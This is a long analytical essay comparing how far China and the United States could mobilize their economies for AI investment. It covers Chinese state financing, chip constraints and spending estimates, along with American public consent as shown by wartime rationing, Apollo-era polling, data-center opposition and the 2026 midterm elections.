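China's leaders would need much less permission than an American president to put a tenth of the economy into AI. The president would need Congress, private lenders or an emergency. In China, the Communist Party controls the legislature, the state owns the largest banks, and the country already invests about 40 percent of its GDP. Even so, China puts a much smaller share of its economy into AI than the United States does.

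### How much investment the state could redirect

If China cut its other investment to the American rate of about 22 percent of GDP, it could put 18 percent of GDP into AI without reducing consumption. That would be about 26 trillion yuan, or $3.9 trillion, a year. As a share of GDP, it would slightly exceed most estimates of the Soviet military burden but be less than half of the wartime benchmark. To reach 40 percent, China would have to stop nearly all other investment, including repairs, or make households consume less. Household consumption is already only about 40 percent of GDP, compared with 70 percent in the United States, according to The AI Track's *China Announces Five-Year Plan Focused on AI and High-Tech Growth*.

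China wouldn't need foreign lenders, because it saves more than it invests. Its property investment has shrunk more than its investment in factories or infrastructure. By official figures, which include some payments for land, property development fell from about 13 percent of GDP in 2021 to 6 percent in 2025. Many builders, steelworks and cement plants now have too little work, as many American factories did in 1939. They could build data centers and power lines quickly, but they can't make advanced chips.

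Electricity is China's clearest advantage. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan's 2026 testimony to a US House committee, reports that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while the United States added roughly 50. About 80 percent of the Chinese additions were wind and solar, which on average produce far less than their capacity. If wind and solar run at 16 percent of capacity and other plants at 50 percent, one year's additions supply an average of about 120 gigawatts, several times what all Chinese data centers could use. Most of that power goes to other customers, but a shortage of chips would limit a Chinese build-up long before a shortage of electricity did.

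### How money reaches a priority project

Chinese officials call their method for pursuing urgent goals the "whole-nation system". The state used it to build an atomic bomb, launch a satellite and, later, win Olympic medals. The current version, used for technologies such as chips, relies more on companies. The Party names a priority, ministries set targets and award subsidies, and state banks lend. Provinces and cities add land, tax breaks and investment in local firms, partly because officials who deliver growth tend to get promoted.

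High-speed rail shows how this works:

1. In 2004 the central government approved a national plan for fast passenger lines.
2. The Ministry of Railways made foreign train makers share their technology with Chinese state companies in return for orders.
3. For each line, the ministry and the provinces along the route set up a joint company. Provinces often paid for their share with land.
4. State banks lent much of the rest, and the ministry sold bonds.
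5. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government sped up construction to protect jobs. Railway investment reached about 840 billion yuan in 2010, or 2 percent of GDP.

By the end of 2025 China had about 50,000 kilometres of high-speed railway, more than the rest of the world combined. World Bank economists estimated in 2019 that the early network had earned the country a return of about 8 percent a year, counting benefits such as passengers' saved time.

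The campaign was also wasteful. The government dismissed the railway minister for corruption in February 2011, and a collision that July killed 40 people. Investment fell to 1.2 percent of GDP that year but later recovered. Many of the newer lines run through thinly populated regions where fares can't cover the interest on the debt, and some finished stations have never opened. The national railway company owes more than 6 trillion yuan, over 4 percent of GDP.

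A private company with those accounts would have lost its lenders, as American railroads did in 1873. The Chinese state kept building, so it could keep an AI build-up going after investors had lost faith in it. But even this campaign peaked at 2 percent of GDP, a smaller share than American companies are spending on AI in 2026.

The state supports AI through many of the same channels. The policy journal American Affairs lists data centers, industry funds, procurement mandates and "compute vouchers", which help firms pay for computing power. It describes the United States as almost the opposite, with light rules for software and heavy ones for construction.

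### What China spends on AI

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. It projects AI capital spending of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, based on the plans of the main technology and telecom companies. For 2027, it projects more than 1.2 trillion yuan. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounts for the largest part of the 2026 increase. By May, it had raised its 2026 budget by at least 25 percent (Feng 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*).

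The GDP shares below assume Chinese output of about 145 trillion yuan in 2026 and American output of $33 trillion. The data-center figures come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), and the revenue comparison comes from *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' AI capital spending, 2026 | $139 billion | about $800 billion |
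| Share of GDP, % | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Data-center capacity, gigawatts | over 24 | 56 |
| Yearly revenue from AI models | $10.7 billion | roughly ten times as much at OpenAI and Anthropic alone |

Other estimates of Chinese spending are somewhat lower. Capital Group's *Artificial Intelligence US vs. China* (2026) projects that the largest Chinese technology companies will spend $118 billion. Roeloffs's *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP* puts Chinese data-center spending at about 0.4 percent of GDP.

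Government money raises the total, but probably not by much. Goldman Sachs analysts, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战* (2026), say policymakers plan to invest 2 trillion yuan in a national computing network between 2026 and 2030, or nearly 0.3 percent of GDP a year. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026) describes the plan as unsettled and mentions a 60 billion yuan national AI fund that started in 2025. Adding the network to Rhodium's figure gives about 0.9 percent of GDP. This counts some spending twice, because Rhodium's estimate already includes state telecom companies, which would probably build part of the network.

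China would have to multiply its company spending by more than 60 to reach 40 percent of GDP, while the United States would have to multiply its own by 17. Even if China matched the current American share of GDP, it would spend only about $520 billion.

Data centers are cheaper to build in China than in the United States. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* reports that facilities and cooling cost much less per megawatt in China, and land and construction are cheaper too. This helps explain how China has over 40 percent of America's data-center capacity while spending about a sixth as much.

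But a megawatt of capacity can power old servers or the newest AI chips, so the gap in AI computing power is much wider. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

### What Beijing wants from AI

China's legislature approved the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The AI Track counts 52 mentions of AI in the draft, up from 11 in the previous plan. The new plan also calls for very large computing clusters, which the government wants to coordinate with the power grid.

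China's AI policy is mostly about using AI. The AI Plus policy is meant to spread it through manufacturing, health care, education, research and government. China's industry minister called AI in manufacturing a mandatory goal, according to City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere*. The original policy, from August 2025, sets a main target of 90 percent use of AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2030, though news summaries often describe this as bringing AI to 90 percent of the economy. Officials could meet much of the target with phones and office software, which wouldn't take anything like a wartime budget.

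Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argues that Chinese policymakers aren't trying to reach AGI, although some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are. In his view, China is running several races at once:

- **Efficiency.** Chinese labs try to get more from fewer chips. Many of their models use only some of their components for each piece of text, or store numbers less precisely to save memory.
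- **Adoption.** Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models. On the hosting site Hugging Face, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads.
- **Physical AI.** China already makes the batteries, motors and sensors that robots need. Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025.

Estimates differ on whether China trails the United States in AI adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a November 2025 Microsoft estimate that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3 percent in the United States. A McKinsey survey earlier that year found almost no difference overall, but more regular use at work in China.

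It's also unclear to what extent Beijing chose these races. Chan attributes the focus partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. Judging by Rhodium's figures, the shortage matters a great deal, and Chinese companies seem to spend much more freely when they can get hardware. Tencent's capital spending drifted down in 2025 because it couldn't get enough AI chips. Total AI spending grew by 33 percent that year, and growth is set to reach 103 percent in 2026, as domestic supply rises and Nvidia's H200 chip becomes easier to buy.

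### Too few chips

China's chip campaign comes closest to a wartime mobilization in priority and command, but it takes up a tiny share of output. Chan compares it to the Manhattan Project, and the telecom company Huawei coordinates many of the factories and equipment makers. The state's main chip fund raised 344 billion yuan for its third round in 2024, about a quarter of 1 percent of a year's GDP.

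Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia had held at least 90 percent of the market. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026. These chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links hundreds of them into large systems. The systems use more power, but that is a sensible trade-off because China has plenty of electricity.

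Manufacturing is harder to fix. The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and ASML can't sell them to China at any price. Chinese factories instead use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. Extra money can speed up this work.

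China has relied heavily on foreign chips. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary first published in Fortune, cites an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power through 2025. It also cites research attributing a quarter of China's AI computing power to capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on such rentals.

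The effects appeared within weeks. Moonshot, which makes the best downloadable model, warned that losing access could lengthen its main release cycle from six months to more than a year, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. If Moonshot is right, the three-month American lead over its models could grow quickly.

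### Debt and weak demand

Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, thinks financing will probably limit Chinese AI more than chips will in the long run. Revenue from the big companies' AI labs covers less than 8 percent of their AI spending in 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had 170 billion yuan of free cash flow in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 they spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in. American companies have met similar pressure on their cash by selling bonds, but Chinese companies rely mainly on shares and bank loans. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying "we simply can't afford to train the largest models".

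Weak consumer demand further limits what China could spend on AI. Chinese technology companies earn much of their cash from online shopping and advertising, which bring in less when households cut spending. The AI Track cites a Citigroup estimate that China would need to invest 20 trillion yuan over five years to bring demand closer to supply. That is ten times the reported budget for the computing network, so a serious effort to raise demand would compete with AI for government money.

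Local governments, which did much of the spending in earlier campaigns, now have weak finances. Their income from selling land fell by more than 40% between 2021 and 2024, and in November 2024 the central government approved a 10 trillion yuan plan to refinance their hidden debts. The central government has much less debt of its own and could borrow to fund AI, but it would then lose the provinces' money and some of their enthusiasm.

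That enthusiasm already worries the central government. Provinces have backed so many solar and electric-car factories that companies have cut prices below cost. In July 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. His question suggests that he doesn't want a wartime build-up at any cost. Reports also often describe Chinese data centers as half empty, although Everlyn and colleagues call that a lazy assumption.

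Some Chinese commentators think the greater danger is spending too little. Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* (2026) argues that America's stock market boom usefully funds AI that private investors would otherwise neglect, and that China, which has no such boom, should use state funds and bank credit and accept some redundant projects. The state could follow this advice, but Rhodium expects any bigger state push to favour chips over AI labs.

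### Whether an authoritarian state could win an industrial race

If AI and robots could build more factories and robots, the race would depend less on who had the best model and more on who built fastest. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought discuss this possibility in *When will AI transform the physical world?* and ask whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI but still gain industrial dominance.

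The historical case for such an advantage is fairly good. In *Regimes and Industrialization*, Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020) used two centuries of data from most of the world's countries to compare a dictatorship with an otherwise similar country that becomes a democracy. Their model predicts that fifteen years after the change, the dictatorship will carry 49 percent more rail freight and manufacturing's share of GDP will be about 3 percentage points higher there. The result for iron and steel is too uncertain to rely on. They argue that autocrats have this advantage because they have to please fewer people, worry more about wars and revolts, and can seize land or crush protests.

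A higher rate of reinvestment could overcome a late start. Suppose an automated sector grows at a rate of 0.8 times the share of output it reinvests. The United States starts a year earlier because it has better AI, but it reinvests only half and grows at a rate of 0.4. China reinvests 80 percent and grows at 0.64. If both sectors start at the same size, China catches up after t years, where

0.64t = 0.4(t + 1)

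which gives t ≈ 1.7. A two-year American head start would last 3.3 years. China might not start level, either, because its manufacturing sector is already more than one and a half times as large as America's. But if the United States also reinvested 80 percent, a smaller Chinese sector would never catch up.

This calculation assumes that China gets good enough AI within a year or two. If it doesn't, its factories will have worse managers and clumsier robots. American AI could also direct factories in other countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of American systems telling German workers how to build robots with German machines. It also notes that the United States and its allies together produce more than half of world output, so China would be competing with a larger bloc. No country can yet make advanced chips on its own, which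 is a serious problem for any country cut off by others.

China could also catch up in AI by copying American models, and the United States could catch up in robotics by taking apart Chinese robots. Davidson thinks the country that is ahead could prevent this only with a large, coordinated effort. Such an effort would be easier for a state that already controls its companies.

The historical evidence also has limits. Gerring and colleagues don't claim that dictatorships get richer faster, and point to disasters such as the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt at rapid industrialization. The economist Max Roser argues that autocracies have often grown fast because they were poor and could catch up. Gerring and colleagues account for income, so poverty alone doesn't explain their result, but most of their evidence comes from countries building familiar industries. A government that can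 order 50,000 kilometres of railway may be worse at choosing which untested robot factories to build.

China's advantage is therefore plausible once everyone knows what to build and speed depends on land, power and saving. It is much weaker while the scarce inputs are better AI and chips, as in 2026.

### How each side's fears feed the other's spending

American chip controls were the main cause of China's crash programme in chips. Chan traces it to the restrictions on Huawei during Donald Trump's first term and the wider export controls of 2022 and 2023. Chinese progress and smuggling then alarmed Washington, which responded with the new rental rule, and Chinese companies then planned to buy more domestic chips. So far this cycle has changed where China spends more than how much it spends.

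Lobbyists in each country also draw arguments from what the other is doing. Caixin Global's commentary cites American spending as a reason for China to hurry. *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, by the American venture capital firm a16z, warns that China is "running away" with robotics, an industry in which investors would profit from more spending. The American boom also helps Chinese exporters. AI-related exports added 1.1 percentage points to China's nominal growth in the first four months of 2026, according to CTech (2026).

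China's low spending weakens the argument that America must hurry to avoid being outspent. If American companies halved their AI budgets, they would still spend almost three times as much as Chinese ones. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern writes that a race is easy to win when only one side is racing, and asks what the winner would do with a lead of a year or two. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would cost too little to decide the outcome.

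People who favour haste can reply that China's restraint may not last. Its companies doubled their spending as soon as they could get more chips, and they have stayed within months of the leaders on a sixth of the budget. This is a good reason to keep advanced chips scarce in China but a poor reason to spend several times more on American data centers. If Chinese companies can stay that close with so much less money, extra spending doesn't seem to buy much of a lead. More data centers also wouldn't help the United States catch up in robots or electricity.

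A US crash programme meant to exploit China's restraint could also end that restraint. If the United States spent trillions of dollars to gain a decisive lead, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to redirect some of those 18 points of GDP to AI, and they wouldn't need voters' approval to do it.

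## Whether the public would accept lower consumption

If AI took 40 percent of output in an economy near full employment and growing at its usual pace, American households would have to cut their consumption by more than a fifth. Americans accepted rationing and steep taxes during the Second World War, but their consumption fell by much less.

### Life under rationing

In January 1942 the US government rationed tires, because Japan was overrunning the Asian plantations that supplied most American rubber. It rationed sugar that spring, and gasoline nationwide by December, mainly to save tires. Most drivers got three or four gallons a week and had to keep below 35 miles an hour. In early 1943 it added shoes (about three pairs a year), canned food, meat and butter. Factories had stopped making civilian cars early in 1942, and soon stopped making refrigerators and radios too.

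In April 1942 the Office of Price Administration froze most prices at their March levels. By the official index, consumer prices rose less than 2 percent a year from the spring of 1943 until the war ended.

The war turned income tax from a tax on the well-off into a tax on almost everyone with a job. About 4 million people owed it in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945. The lowest rate rose from 4 to 23 percent and the highest reached 94 percent. From 1943, employers took the tax out of each pay packet.

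### How far living standards fell

Officially, real consumption per person was about 10 percent higher in 1944 than in 1939. But that figure depends on the price index, which price controls make unreliable. Sellers could keep to the legal price but use worse cloth, stop making their cheapest lines, or refuse to sell a scarce item unless the customer also bought something unwanted. Others sold on the black market. If true prices in 1944 were 10 percent above the official ones, consumption per person was about the same as in 1939.

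In 1992 the economic historian Robert Higgs found that American consumption per person fell by more than 6 percent between 1941 and 1943 and was still below its 1941 level in 1945. He used a price index that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had corrected for wartime price controls. Higgs thought even these figures understated the decline in living standards, since people also worked longer hours and crowded into poor housing near war plants. Hugh Rockoff, who wrote a history of American price controls, describes many of the same evasions of the controls but gives them more credit for holding inflation down.

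For many American families, the Second World War postponed consumption more than it eliminated it. Civilians mostly went without durable goods, and they saved about a quarter of their disposable income, which many spent on cars and refrigerators after 1945. They ate more meat per person in 1944 than before the war. Some accounts make the home front sound much worse. Hunt (2025), in *World War AI*, writes that the government brought in rationing because markets had failed to prevent widespread hunger.

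Britain had less idle capacity than the United States during the Second World War and cut consumption more. Consumption per person fell by roughly 15 percent, and people bought about a third less clothing. Food rationing began in January 1940 and didn't end completely until 1954. An American build-up in the 2020s would start near full employment, so Britain is probably the better guide.

Cutting consumption as deeply as either country did would not raise AI spending to a wartime share of GDP today. Household consumption is about 68 percent of American GDP, so a cut as deep as the one Higgs found would free about 4 percent of GDP, and a cut on the British scale about 10 percent. If all the money freed by the British-scale cut went to AI, on top of what the five big firms already spend, AI spending would reach between 12 and 13 percent of GDP.

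### Consent during the war and after it

Between 1943 and 1945, 85 to 90 percent of the Americans Gallup asked said their income tax was fair, even though it was the highest most of them had ever paid. Rationing also had broad support, although roughly a fifth of people in wartime polls thought buying on the black market was sometimes justified.

This consent faded soon after the fighting ended. By early 1946 the share of Americans who called their income tax fair had dropped to about 62 percent. That autumn ranchers held back cattle because of price controls, and butchers ran out of meat. Truman lifted the controls on meat three weeks before the congressional elections, but Republicans, campaigning on the slogan "Had enough?", still won both houses. In Britain, resentment of continued rationing helped return the Conservatives to power in 1951. Governments trying to sustain such a programme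 through a long peacetime rivalry would face voters like those of 1946.

### Apollo never had firm support

The Moon programme is the closest American example of a technology race in peacetime, and most people didn't want to pay for it. In 1961 Gallup told respondents that sending a man to the Moon would cost $40 billion, or about $225 a person, and asked whether they wanted that amount spent. 33 percent said yes and 58 percent said no. Roger Launius, the former NASA historian, found that for most of the 1960s more people thought the government was spending too much on space than supported the cost. A majority called Apollo worth the money only around the time of the first landing, in July 1969.

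Congress paid for Apollo without majority public support, but it spread the cost over a decade, and no household had to give up meat or a car. A president can therefore run an expensive race without majority support as long as it costs less than 1 percent of GDP a year. Apollo is not evidence that voters would accept a programme ten or forty times as large.

### Racing or slowing down

American public opinion is further from supporting a race in 2026 than it was in 1961. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a September survey of 2,140 adults, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. The share who said too fast was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans.

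Other pollsters asked what companies should do. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults in which 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause, as did 44 percent of people who had voted for Trump.

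Opinion divides more evenly when a question mentions a rival. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents to the Politico poll were split on whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the September survey thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

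More than a third of Americans in a Pew survey named China as the world leader in AI (Seth, 2026, *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*). Yet only 8 percent of Americans say that AI is moving too slowly, which suggests that fear of being second is not enough to make people want to race.

In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents expected AI products to bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The Chinese sample was online and better educated than the country as a whole, and people who like AI products may not be willing to consume less for the sake of AI. Chinese households already consume an unusually small share of GDP, though this was never put to a public vote.

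### What people would pay

In the most useful poll, the London firm Public First asked 2,093 American adults in January 2026 about a data center near them and then added hypothetical increases in their energy bills. Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*, put the tipping point for most people between $10 and $25 a month. At $25, only 39 percent of those who had been open to a local data center still supported it, and 48 percent opposed it. At $50, opposition rose to almost 60 percent.

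These sums are tiny compared with the cost of a wartime mobilization. The table divides the extra cost of a larger AI programme among about 135 million American households, assuming that they pay for all of it and the economy doesn't grow.

| AI spending, % of GDP | Consumption given up per household, $ a month | Multiple of $25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 550 | 22 |
| 10 | 1,570 | 63 |
| 20 | 3,600 | 144 |
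| 40 | 7,700 | 307 |

The figures are averages, and a government could take more from the rich. They also include things households consume without paying directly, such as treatment covered by health insurance. People may also tolerate a tax for national defense that they would resent on an electricity bill. Still, even the figure in the first row is more than twenty times the increase that turned most supporters away.

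Support also depends on who is asking for it. Half of the January respondents backed building more data centers in the United States. When the question described this as a push by Trump to develop AI, support among Kamala Harris voters fell from 49 to 28 percent. AI executives might be no better at winning support, since 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in them.

### Opposition to data centers

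Americans turned against local data centers quickly. In November 2025, YouGov found more support than opposition, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). By the following summer, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reported four opponents for every supporter. An August poll reported in Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026) suggested that Texans were slightly more favorable.

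| Date | Sample | Where the data center would be | Support, % | Oppose, % | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1,000 adults | In their area | 40 | 32 | Axios |
| January 2026 | 2,093 adults | Within three miles of home | 37 | 28 | Plautz and Marshall |
| February–March 2026 | Adult citizens | In their area | 21 | 49 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| June–July 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | In their area | 14 | 61 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
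| August 2026 | 1,200 Texan voters | In their community | 30 | 57 | Bickerton |

Pollsters word the question differently, so the two Annenberg rows are the safest comparison. People's general view of AI hardly changed over those four months, which suggests they were reacting to the data centers rather than to AI. Using AI made no difference either, with 60 percent of its heaviest users opposing a data center nearby. It isn't clear how much of the opposition is about money. Electricity prices and blackouts were the top worry in the January poll, but in YouGov's poll the effect on a community's quality of life mattered twice as much as electricity prices.

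People voted the same way when they had the chance. On 3 November 2026 there were 41 local measures in 10 states, by the CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks down the results:

- Voters approved 27 measures against data centers, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums.
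- They defeated 13 measures in favour, seven of which were non-binding statements of support.
- The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

These places weren't a random sample, because a town usually votes on data centers only after somebody has proposed one or started a petition. More than half of the measures were in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that several towns there banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, about a fortieth of what a large AI campus needs. It also cites a poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction, so opposition extended beyond the towns that voted.

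Texas matters far more to the industry than any of these towns, because about a quarter of the planned American build-out is there. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November, promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. Two days after the election she repeated that "we need to stop what we are doing with data centers" (Quasim 2026, *Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa vows to halt data center expansion*). In 2025 the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott, called Texas the epicentre of AI development, but he halted permits himself in September 2026.

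### What AI did to the midterm vote

Analysts disagree about how much this affected the congressional elections, which the Democrats won. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped the Democrats and that campaign groups favouring faster AI gained little from their spending. Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, 2026, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*). But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

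Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says that a majority of voters told exit pollsters data centers were a top issue. Both findings could be right, because someone can care about data centers and still vote mainly on prices or on Trump. Buchanan's respondents did want Democrats to crack down on AI companies.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) treats the results as a defeat for the industry because 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication had records favouring AI. This is weak evidence because Republicans in Congress are much friendlier to data centers than Democrats are, so in any bad year for the party, many of those who lost would be supporters of the industry.

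Politicians' behaviour is more telling than the vote counts. Even if AI decided few votes, politicians acted as though it could lose them some. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that members of both parties across the country had reversed their positions on data centers. In Pennsylvania, 56 percent of voters approved of Democratic governor Josh Shapiro overall, but only 24 percent approved of his handling of data centers. He soon announced stricter rules.

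### Local costs and national gains

Supporters of the race argument can reply that people often want the country to build things that they oppose next door. This is partly true, since support in the January poll was 13 points higher for data centers in the country as a whole than for ones within three miles of home. A company that loses a vote in one Ohio town can also build in the next county.

But voters don't seem ready to put the national interest first when it conflicts with local needs. The Center Square's *Data center opposition more important than competition with China* reports a June poll of 2,585 registered voters in which 54 percent said data centers weren't worth the strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29 percent said building more was important for national security and competing with China. Even Trump voters were split almost equally, 44 to 41. In an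 August poll of 2,533 voters, The Center Square found that 68 percent would let communities limit data centers that strained local resources, while 22 percent wanted communities to accept the strain for growth and the country's technological future.

Most critics would still accept data centers under certain conditions. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two answers to the argument that America must build to compete with China. An answer that called for protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their share beat the China argument by 44 points, while one that called for slowing or stopping construction beat it by only 4. Hinojosa's demands are mostly for consumer protections of this sort, including proof that households won't pay more for power or water. The Trump administration has similarly gotten technology companies to sign a "ratepayer protection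 pledge" to secure their own electricity, according to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas*. A boom could continue on these terms if companies stayed profitable enough to pay the extra cost, but a wartime mobilization could not, because it needs households to bear part of the cost.

### Whether an attack would change people's minds

Public opinion could change quickly in an emergency, as it did after Pearl Harbor. Views on data centers are probably easier to change than most. In January, about a quarter of survey respondents didn't know what a data center was or gave a wrong answer, and 36 percent neither supported nor opposed having one nearby. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found that local support had fallen from a little under half to about 20 percent in six months. A frightening event could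 presumably raise it as quickly.

Hunt expects the industry to try to create a wartime mood without an attack, by telling people that national survival depends on winning an arms race. By Hunt's measure, media claims that heavy AI spending is necessary to compete with China reached a record level in November 2025. Support for local data centers fell sharply over the following months, so the message alone doesn't seem to have worked.

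Hunt also identifies a difference from the Second World War that would remain even after an attack. The war gave millions of unemployed Americans jobs, and their wages made the sacrifices easier to bear. Hunt argues that the AI build-out will create no net new jobs and that its purpose is to replace workers. The claim about new jobs is too strong for the construction phase, which needs many electricians and builders. But much of the public also expects AI to reduce employment. In the Annenberg survey, people who expected AI to harm employment outnumbered those who expected it to help by 46 points. A government would therefore be asking workers to consume less in order to build machines that many of them expect to take their jobs.

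### How much anyone has given up so far

Companies can spend their own money without the public's consent, and the five big firms roughly doubled their capital spending in the same year that opposition to data centers surged. But they also need permits and power lines, which opponents can block. Plautz and Marshall cite an estimate by the research firm Data Center Watch that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025, before most of the shift in opinion.

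The public has tolerated the AI boom while paying very little for it. Americans pay no special tax for AI, and no government has rationed anything to supply it. Memory chips cost more, but people notice the cost of electricity most, and many were struggling to pay for it before the boom reached its present size. In a November 2025 Consumer Reports survey of 2,146 adults, 68 percent said home energy costs strained their finances.

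American electricity prices rose by 6.7 percent in 2025, partly because of storms and repairs to old equipment. One study by consultants found that data centers hadn't yet raised prices nationally, although other evidence links them to higher prices on the grid that serves parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic. Even if data centers had caused the whole increase, it would amount to roughly $10 a month on a typical household bill of about $145. That is less than a fiftieth of what each household would have to give up for AI to reach even 5 percent of GDP.
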